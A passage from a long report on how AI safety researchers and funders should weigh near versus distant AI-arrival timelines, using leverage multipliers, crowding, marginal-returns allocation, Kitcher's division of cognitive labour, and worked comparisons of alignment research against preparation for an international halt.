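MacAskill's estimates are much lower than Taylor's, mostly because he doubts that enough powerful people will have good values. This matters little when comparing dates, which depends only on the ratio between each person's estimates. The value for 2035 is 1.29 times the value for 2027 by Taylor's estimates and 1.54 times by MacAskill's. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 future should therefore prefer to work on the 2027 future only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill).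 These thresholds assume that the two futures are equally likely. If 2035 is twice as likely, they double to about 2.6 and 3.1 points.

Taylor's four chances for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. The correction reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 1.93 to about 1.75 and leaves the order unchanged.

The authors don't much trust the order either. They call several of the inputs "illegible guesses". They first expected that the later AI arrived, the better the future would be, but changed their minds after considering how much influence China might gain. They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They mainly want readers to accept that v belongs in the calculation.

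Even so, their estimates put a rough limit on how much v matters. Differences of 29% or 54% are small compared with a tenfold difference in how much work other people do. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If total effort on AI safety grew steadily at those rates, it would be between 2 and 6 times as large by the end of 2035 as by the end of 2027, and between 6 and 56 times as large by the end of 2045. If leverage falls in proportion to total effort, crowding outweighs the difference in v between 2027 and 2035 even at 10% annual growth.

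### Researchers and funders

Taylor and MacAskill still give different advice to different people. They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably prepare for AI arriving soon. They think funders should plan for it arriving closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well without time to start organisations or train staff. If AI arrives later, the same money might pay for a vast number of human-controlled AI researchers.

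The funder's reason is a mild form of what this report calls hopelessness. If AI arrives soon, extra money does little to help, so b in the leverage formula is low for money and higher for expertise. A researcher who shifted focus to 2035 because funders did would be copying a discount that doesn't apply to researchers.

For trajectory impact, the paper tentatively recommends dates around 2045. People are more likely to avoid takeover if AI arrives then, and another two decades of thought may reveal better ways to improve the future. But people concerned about AI safety have close links with today's leading companies, and would probably have less influence over a government project or one in China. The paper reaches no conclusion on whether these effects make v easier or harder to raise, so its advice relies mostly on the higher chance of avoiding takeover.

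### Levin's leverage-adjusted distribution

Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?* (2026), on the blog of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, combines dates and leverage in one calculation. It recommends asking when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI's effects, instead of when AI will reach some level of ability. Those decisions may come years before or after AI reaches that level, and people have probably already made some of them.

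Levin takes the importance of each period from a conversation with Greenblatt. He then multiplies it by an estimate of leverage and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The last column below shows the results with the final multiplier changed from 1/3 to 1.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Levin's multiplier | Adjusted share | Adjusted share if the last multiplier is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
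| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 35% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 19% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 15% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 31% |

The years after 2036 contain the largest share of important decisions but get the smallest share of the weight, 13%. This discount on distant AI depends heavily on one multiplier. Setting it to 1 raises the weight on those years to 31% and moves them from last place to second.

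That number has a weak basis. Levin adapted the multipliers from the median answers to a slightly different question in Coefficient Giving's 2024 internal survey. He warns that they could be "totally wrong" and thinks the arguments for higher ratios are about as good as those for lower ones. A multiplier of 1 for the last period might suit someone who works on trajectory impact, since Taylor and MacAskill expect leverage on that problem to be highest when AI arrives late.

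Levin applies the distribution to a master's degree in public policy that takes up 2027 and 2028. In his example, the degree makes its holder 40% more effective until 2036 and has no effect after that. Using the importance figures alone, working straight away scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points. Studying scores slightly more, with nothing before 2029 and 1.4 × 45 = 63 points afterwards. If leverage before 2029 is three times as high, working straight away scores 90 points, while studying still scores 63.

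This choice depends on the multiplier for the years before 2029, and the two options are equal when it is 1.2. The multiplier for the years after 2036 has no effect. For a student deciding whether to enrol, what a new graduate could achieve before 2029 therefore matters much more than how crowded AI safety will be in 2040.

### Sorting the considerations

A multiplier of 3 or 1/3 combines several judgments. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists most of the common ones. The table groups these, and some of Taylor and MacAskill's, by the reason they support.

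| Consideration | Future it counts against | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More governments, donors and researchers will have joined in | Distant AI | Crowding |
| The risk of takeover will be lower | Distant AI | Default success |
| Today's methods learn from human text, which may make AI unusually easy to align | Near AI | Default success |
| Treaties, research fields and careers take too long to build | Near AI | Hopelessness |
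| The current US administration is unlikely to regulate | Near AI | Hopelessness |
| It is hard to predict which companies, methods and leaders will matter | Distant AI | A mild form of hopelessness, for work done now |
| Junior staff will become more senior, and savings will grow | Near AI | None; people will have more effort to give |
| The future without takeover may be worth more or less | Depends on the dates | None; the value at stake differs |

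Several of these discounts apply only to some kinds of work. Distant AI is hard to predict, which makes it less valuable to design a control system for a model nobody can describe yet, but training people who can design one later keeps most of its value. The administration's reluctance to regulate does not hinder a safety team inside an AI company.

Judgments about how neglected a scenario is can also become out of date. Delaney argues that the few people who take a near-term acceleration of AI seriously have outsized influence because most of the world does not. That is still partly true, but after the White House accord and the open letter from AI companies' employees, this scenario is less neglected than it was in January.

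Delaney finds the case for near AI slightly stronger overall and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's timelines, the date by which one thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving. In Kokotajlo's forecast, that date is around the start of 2029. But Delaney considers this rule very simplistic and thinks people should specialise, with company and key government staff preparing for very near AI and school pupils preparing for AI that arrives later.

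### Counting other people's effort twice

People are most likely to count the same effort twice when AI is distant, since other people's work is a large part of why distant AI seems safe. Suppose the risk of takeover would be 30% if governments did nothing new, and governments have a 70% chance of removing the danger completely. The overall risk is then 9%, and a project that removes a tenth of the remaining risk would lower it by 0.9 percentage points.

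The 9% already accounts for the 70% chance that governments solve the problem. Someone assessing the project would count that chance twice if they started from the 9% and then reasoned that the project has only a 30% chance of mattering because governments will probably succeed anyway. This would reduce the project's apparent benefit to 0.27 points, less than a third of its real benefit.

Published arguments make it easy to count the same factor twice. Forethought gives lower risk and greater resources as two reasons to expect fewer excellent opportunities if AI arrives late. Elsewhere, it explains the lower risk partly by those greater resources. Levin's argument from neglectedness already covers both the people who will join the field and the progress they will have made. If someone accepts the multiplier of 1/3 and then reduces it again because distant AI is safer, they count that progress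 twice.

Both discounts can still be correct, because other people's work affects leverage in two ways. Suppose near AI arrives after 3,000 researcher-years of effort with a 50% chance of success, and distant AI arrives after 30,000. With b = 1, distant AI has a 91% chance of success, and one more researcher-year raises that chance by about a thirtieth as much as it would for near AI. Diminishing returns account for a factor of 10 in this difference, and the flatter curve for a factor of 3.

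Dividing by ten again for crowding would make distant AI look 300 times less promising than near AI instead of 30 times.

The two discounts also depend on the same forecast of how much effort other people will put in, so they are not independent evidence. If effort only doubles, to 6,000 researcher-years, the chance of success rises to 67%, and one more researcher-year adds 44% as much as it would for near AI. The thirtyfold discount then shrinks to little more than twofold.

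The opposite error is leaving out future effort. According to *ITN 201*, people tend to overestimate how neglected a future problem is when it is already gaining attention, since it will probably attract much more investment. A comparison of dates should count the work that others are likely to do before each date, but only once.

### Is near AI beyond help?

Some people discount near AI because they expect humanity to fail if it arrives soon. The forum question *When you plan according to your AI timelines* gives AI a 70% chance of arriving within twenty years, but plans around a date roughly thirty years away, because in most futures where people align AI successfully, they gained extra time first. Delaney includes a similar argument under Ladish's phrase "playing to your outs".

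Delaney also describes the reverse argument, which he calls "firefighting". Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall may expect most catastrophes to happen when AI arrives unusually soon, and so prepare for near AI. Firefighting covers only futures where humanity fails, just as the earlier argument covers only those where it succeeds, and neither measures how much difference effort would make to the outcome.

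Suppose near and distant AI are equally likely, with a 10% chance of success if AI is near and an 80% chance if it is distant. The table compares five ways to weight the two timelines, assuming equal stakes and the same b.

| Weighted by | Near AI | Distant AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probability alone | 50% | 50% |
| Share of successes | 11% | 89% |
| Share of failures | 82% | 18% |
| Priority, if total effort is equal | 36% | 64% |
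| Priority, if distant AI gets ten times the effort | 85% | 15% |

If total effort is equal, distant AI deserves more weight, but much less than its share of successes suggests. Once crowding is included, near AI deserves most of the weight despite its poor odds. This result reverses only if effort is less than about 18% as effective at changing the odds for near AI as for distant AI. That could be true of work that needs a decade, but showing it requires evidence about the work itself.

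A participant in the discussion of *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help* says that if nothing people could do would work within three years, they should stop trying to help in the three-year case and turn to slower projects. The participant doesn't claim that nothing would work that fast, and some projects are quick. Delaney thinks internal policy at AI companies can matter on very short timelines, and Forethought adds detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques.

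Other work can't go faster however many people join. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, by Ord, compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. Research that needs a long series of discoveries has the same difficulty, although people could leave an unfinished theory for AI researchers to continue. Hopelessness is therefore a good reason not to start a ten-year programme solely for AI that arrives in 2028, but it doesn't justify ignoring that possibility altogether.

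The forum poster also sees great urgency, because humanity gets thirty years only if somebody works to delay AI. That work has to happen early, even though its benefit is to make distant AI more likely. If everyone planned only for the later date, nobody would bring it about. A commenter objects to planning around any median, since a 10% chance that a new virus is extremely lethal would be a reason to prepare for that possibility as well as the more likely ones.

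### Broad timelines and work that transfers

Ord agrees that the possibility of AI arriving soon is more neglected, and thinks this sometimes matters more than whether a project finishes in time. But he suspects that people who work on AI safety have moved from hedging against early AI to betting on it. He argues for slower work using the example of a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

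A loss of that size often isn't enough to change the decision. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a July interview, Ord says that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value but could still be the best choice if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as a quick one. Few projects have such an advantage. Ord's examples are projects that grow. One is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities, and which more than 10,000 people have since joined.

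He also expects distant AI to arrive in a very different world. Nine years ago, today's dominant large language models did not exist. By 2035 there may be different leading companies, high unemployment and a public that demands regulation. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord gave the example of a European AI project, which would be pointless if AI is two years away but could be the most important thing to build if it is ten years away. In the terms used here, a political option that is hopeless if AI arrives soon can become affectable if it arrives later.

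Greenblatt agreed with the essay that people should consider a broad range of dates for AI's arrival, but replied that most of them should still focus on near AI. This is partly because he thinks near AI is riskier and more neglected, and that people can design work for it more precisely. He also expects work for near AI to remain fairly useful if AI arrives late, while work for distant AI helps less if AI arrives early. A test for deception built for 2028 could still be useful in 2038, but a recruitment programme for schoolchildren would have achieved almost nothing by 2028.

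Suppose the test does 10 units of good if AI is near and 4 if it is distant, while the recruitment programme does 0 and 12. The test is the better choice if the probability of near AI is above 44%. If the test were useless for distant AI, that threshold would be 55%. Near-AI work that also helps if AI is distant is therefore worthwhile at a lower probability of near AI, but that probability still has to be estimated.

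Work that prepares for near AI can also do harm if AI arrives late. A commenter replied to Greenblatt that Anthropic and other companies have used the possibility of early AI to justify advancing the technology themselves. Ord worries that safety advocates will compromise their principles to please whoever holds power, or lose credibility when a date they have publicised passes without incident. If a project does 10 units of good if AI arrives soon but 3 units of harm if it arrives late, it beats the recruitment programme only when the probability of near AI is above 60%.

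Greenblatt's claim is more convincing for technical tools than for political strategy. Software and trained researchers remain useful if a forecast turns out wrong, but an alliance with a particular administration may become a liability. Delaney similarly expects people to find it easier to switch from preparing for near AI to preparing for distant AI than the reverse. The exception is building a community, which nobody can rush at the end.

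Transfer is also separate from all three reasons for a discount. If the estimate that the test for deception does 4 units of good in the distant future already allows for other tests, crowding does not reduce it further. Those 4 units should be counted as part of the distant future's value. Raising the multiplier for near AI because the work transfers would be a mistake, since transfer does not make near AI easier to influence. The distant future may deserve a large discount for some projects and still supply much of the value of this one.

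## Dividing effort once the reasons are separated

### Equal marginal returns

One person can use the three discounts to choose where to spend the next year. A whole field can work on several futures at once, so it also needs a way to divide its people among them. The usual rule, which economists call equalising marginal returns, is to keep moving effort to the future where one more unit does the most good, until one more unit would do equal good in every future that receives any. A future where even the first unit would do less good than that gets nothing.

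*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) explains how Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, applies the rule to global health. In one example, a funder chooses between treating malaria in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer in the United States. In 2019 malaria killed about 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa, while tumours killed about 7,420 in all high-income countries. Preventive malaria medicine costs $5 to $6.50 per child per year. The funder starts with malaria and pays for the cheapest opportunities first. Each further dollar saves fewer lives, and once a dollar does no more good against malaria than against cancer, the funder pays for both. Oehlsen adds that no existing philanthropic organisation is large enough to reach that point.

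The common measure for AI futures is priority. When the stakes are equal, a future's priority is how much one more researcher-year adds to the overall chance of success.

### How many people should follow the same advice

In the four-future example, one more researcher-year has a priority of 37.5 in the affectable future and 8.8 in the easy one. If the affectable future's chance of success stayed at 50%, its effort would have to grow from 100 to about 425 researcher-years (0.0375 ÷ 0.0000882) before the two priorities were equal. But extra effort should also raise the chance of success, which makes the curve flatter, so the priorities become equal sooner. With b = 1, this happens at about 312 researcher-years, when the affectable future's chance of success is 76%.

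Suppose 1,000 newcomers arrive at once, each to work for a year, and work aimed at one future does nothing in the others. The first 212 should then all choose the affectable future.

| Future | Researcher-years now | Newcomers if all choose the current top priority | Newcomers with equal marginal returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 0 | 82 |
| Hopeless | 100 | 0 | 204 |
| Crowded | 2,000 | 0 | 171 |
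| Affectable | 100 | 1,000 | 543 |
| Overall chance of success (now 66.90%) | | 73.15% | 73.85% |

If all 1,000 newcomers choose the affectable future, the last ones add about an eighth as much as they would in the easy future, and less than they would in the hopeless one. The total loss compared with the best split is only 0.7 percentage points, because more than half of them should choose the affectable future in any case. The hopeless future should get more newcomers than the easy one, because the easy future has little risk left to remove and each newcomer to the hopeless future barely reduces what the next can add.

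The same mistake does much more harm when people leave existing work. Suppose some of the 100 researchers working on the easy future move to the affectable one. Moving about 42 is best, and raises the overall chance of success by 0.7 percentage points. If 90 move, the easy future's chance falls from 98% to 83%, and the overall chance falls by 4.4 points. All 90 may have calculated correctly from the original figures, but those figures only gave the gain from one person moving while the other 99 stayed.

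People in a field can avoid this by announcing their moves and recalculating as others act. Announcements also help with the opposite problem, in which everyone waits for someone else to act.

### Steinhardt's reply to Shlegeris

For example, Jacob Steinhardt points out that everyone else may already be working on the futures with even odds of catastrophe. If nobody is working on futures with a 90% chance of catastrophe, he thinks a newcomer should probably choose those.

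Steinhardt also suggests that the problem may be more tractable where the chance of catastrophe is 10% than where it is 50%. The logistic curve is about 2.8 times as steep at 50% as at 10%, so with equal effort the 10% future is the better choice if b is more than about 2.8 times as large in that future.

Many ideas are useful in more than one future, and so are recruitment, skills and organisations. In the four-future example, the priorities add up to 52.2. A general project that helps in all four is as good as one aimed only at the affectable future if it is 72% as effective in each. Once the affectable future has received enough effort to match the easy one, that threshold falls to 37%. General work therefore becomes more attractive as a field corrects its worst gaps. Steinhardt doesn't think this consideration outweighs all others, and applies it only to work that is neglected enough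 to produce distinct ideas and organisations, rather than more of what machine learning researchers already do.

### Why good judgment can put everyone in one place

Scientists face a similar problem when they choose research methods. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any individual chemist a better chance, so they all use X-rays, and none of them has found the structure yet.

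Suppose using X-rays has at most a 50% chance of working, building models has at most a 30% chance, and the two never both work. A method with n chemists working on it reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−0.1n) of its maximum chance. If 100 chemists all use X-rays, their chance of success is 50%. If 53 use X-rays and 47 build models, the chance that one group succeeds is about 79%.

Kitcher finds that selfish chemists may do better than high-minded ones. If everyone who uses the winning method has an equal chance of a prize, the less popular method attracts chemists because fewer people would compete for the prize. In this example, about 63 chemists settle on one method and 37 on the other, which also gives a 79% chance of success.

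This solution assumes that the chemists know how many people use each method and how likely each is to work. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a project page with nearly the same title as Kitcher's paper, reports that such models behave qualitatively differently when two key assumptions are slightly weakened. AI safety researchers rarely know either number, so ambition alone probably won't divide them well among approaches. Funders can help because they see many proposals at once.

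### Plans with more than one branch

A field can also look for futures that its main plans leave out. In *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, Michael Dickens examines the safety plan Google published in April 2025, which he considers the best from a leading AI company. He lists eight conditions that it depends on, including:

- AI improves without unexpectedly large jumps.
- Tests reveal dangerous capabilities if they exist.
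- Google gives enough computing power to alignment research when it could do something more profitable.
- An AI system that is useful enough to solve alignment is not itself an existential threat.

If the eight conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all eight were true would be only 43%. Dickens would add actions that depend on other conditions, so that if two of three conditions are false, the action that depends on the third can still work. Google's plan has some of this breadth because it includes work both on giving models good aims and on limiting the harm if their aims are bad.

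Dickens thinks the broadest published plan is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher of MIRI's technical governance team. The paper describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rates the risks of each.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
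| US national project | The US government races to build superintelligence and control its spread | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Companies lead and governments intervene little | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Rival powers deter each other from dangerous development | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Harmful lock-in" means that bad values or conditions become permanent, as they might under a stable global dictatorship. These ratings are the authors' own judgments, and their preference for a halt depends on their view that alignment is very hard.

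They call the other three scenarios "reckless and dangerous" but still list research that would make them safer. They mark emergency response plans and the protection of secret AI methods as useful in all four scenarios, and the monitoring of known computing power as useful in three. A funder who isn't sure which scenario to expect could start with these.

The four scenarios cover politics better than they cover the difficulty of alignment. A funder could prepare for all of them and still have no plan for a future in which alignment is easy and the main danger is what people do with obedient AI.

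### When breadth wastes effort

Taking all three of Dickens's actions is better than taking one if they cost nothing, but three teams may need three times the money. With a fixed budget, each action gets less, and some projects achieve almost nothing below a certain size.

Kitcher's second model covers this case. Returns grow slowly at first, then quickly once enough people have joined, and then level off. Suppose the two methods again have maximum chances of 50% and 30%, but each needs 100 chemists to reach its maximum. Splitting 100 chemists evenly gives a 40% chance of success, worse than the 50% from putting everyone on X-rays. If each method needs only 50 chemists, an even split gives 80%.

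A single researcher also can't start a project that needs twenty. Kitcher observes that a laboratory director can make a neglected method worthwhile by moving a whole group to it, even when no individual could. A funder can do the same by paying for a complete team, or by promising money if other funders supply the rest.

Some futures should get no effort even without a minimum scale. If the field in the four-future example could reassign all 2,300 of its researcher-years, equalizing marginal returns would put about 1,620 in the crowded future, 527 in the affectable one, 153 in the easy one and none in the hopeless one. The hopeless future would get none until the field grew to about 2,740 researcher-years.

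The crowded future would still get 70% of the effort. Because it already has 2,000 researcher-years, an individual is right not to join it, but that doesn't mean most of the existing effort should move elsewhere. *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* similarly advises donors to support whatever the largest funders underfund by the donors' own values, which may not be the cause they would give most to if they controlled all the money. A small donor can reasonably put everything into one future even though the field as a whole should cover several.

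Fixed shares are a poor substitute for this comparison. A foundation that reserves a quarter of its budget for each future will fund weak projects in one while rejecting strong ones in another. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* describes the alternative as equalising marginal values across years as well as causes. A foundation following that rule would save money if it expected to find better projects next year.

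### Checking each discount

Nobody can measure these returns precisely, so a field should keep checking the estimates behind its discounts. Before it has better estimates, it can also take some steps that require few resources.

| Reason | Quantity to check | Evidence that would reverse the discount | Cheapest useful step meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default success | Remaining risk | The supposed cause of success fails an independent test, and the risk looks closer to 10% than 2% | Pay outsiders to test that cause |
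| Hopelessness | Effectiveness of available actions | A small trial works, or someone with power becomes willing to act | Keep one small team looking for better actions |
| Crowding | Relevant effort | Few people work on the specific problem, or a major funder leaves | Ask the main teams what they are doing and what they have stopped doing |

Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* supports rechecking whether a cause is hopeless. The funder now gives tractability somewhat less weight than in its early years because a cause that looks intractable in year two may be tractable in year five. It cites its early support for campaigns to allow more housing, which later won reforms in New York and California. Because the funder chose this success from its own record, the example doesn't show how often such efforts succeed. Coefficient Giving also finds that donors with expertise can identify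 valuable opportunities in crowded fields.

### Alignment research or preparation for a halt?

Suppose a foundation has $100 million to divide between technical alignment research and preparation for an international halt, such as developing ways to verify that countries have stopped training dangerous models. It might discount the preparation as hopeless because a halt is unlikely. The most detailed estimates available are for Plan A in *AI 2040*, a long slowdown that includes pauses and would need much of the same preparation.

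Kokotajlo and his co-authors consider something like Plan A 5–20% likely. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%, according to the interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of his co-authors, is more optimistic. It estimates a 95% chance of a great future if countries carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50% with a crude slowdown that limits computing power without exempting safety research, and 20% with no slowdown.

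By these figures, moving from a crude slowdown to a good one raises the chance of a great future by 45 percentage points, compared with 30 for moving from no slowdown to a crude one. The co-author warns that a slowdown that comes too early or is badly governed could do harm, either by using up political will or by leaving the world with more computing power for a faster race when the deal ends. Preparation could therefore be valuable even if it doesn't make a deal more likely. If the chance of a deal is 10% and perfect preparation turns a crude slowdown into a good one, preparation adds 4.5 points to the overall chance of a great future. With Kokotajlo's 15% risk of catastrophe, it adds at most 3.5 points.

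To compare this with alignment research, assume that $100 million would increase relevant technical effort by 10% and b = 1. Assume also that the first $20 million of preparation closes a fifth of the gap between a crude slowdown and a good one, and the next $80 million closes only another tenth. The gains are in percentage points and ignore a small overlap between the two kinds of work.

| Division of the $100 million | Gain from research | Gain from preparation | Total |
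|---|---|---|---|
| All to research | 1.65 | 0 | 1.65 |
| All to preparation | 0 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| $80 million to research, $20 million to preparation | 1.33 | 0.90 | 2.23 |

The foundation should pay for some preparation even though a deal probably won't happen, as long as there are good first projects. It could not buy a full verification system, since Rodriguez and Cox put the initial hardware at several billion dollars, but it could pay for designs and trials. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) proposes equipment that would restrict data centres to running existing models, audits that protect private information, and research on how a country might hide a secret AI project. Barnett and Scher ask which parts of an off switch people must develop well in advance and which they could add at short notice, and the foundation should pay first for the parts that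 need an early start.

Some of the money could go to people who turn research into laws and procedures. Dickens's landscape report for Rethink Priorities, which covered 77 organisations, found that this kind of advocacy and communication is neglected.

The division also depends on whether preparation needs a minimum amount of funding to work. If it achieves nothing with less than $50 million, a $20 million grant is wasted and the total falls to 1.33 points. If $50 million would close 30% of the gap, the foundation should give preparation the full $50 million and research the other $50 million, for a total of about 2.2 points.

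Crowding in either research or preparation could change the best division. If only half the existing technical effort is relevant to misalignment, $100 million increases relevant effort by 20% instead of 10%. Giving everything to research then adds 3.2 points, while the 80–20 division adds 3.5, so the division is still better. But if a government pays for the first $20 million of preparation, the foundation should give all its money to research, because each further million spent on preparation adds only about 0.006 points, compared with 0.016 for research.
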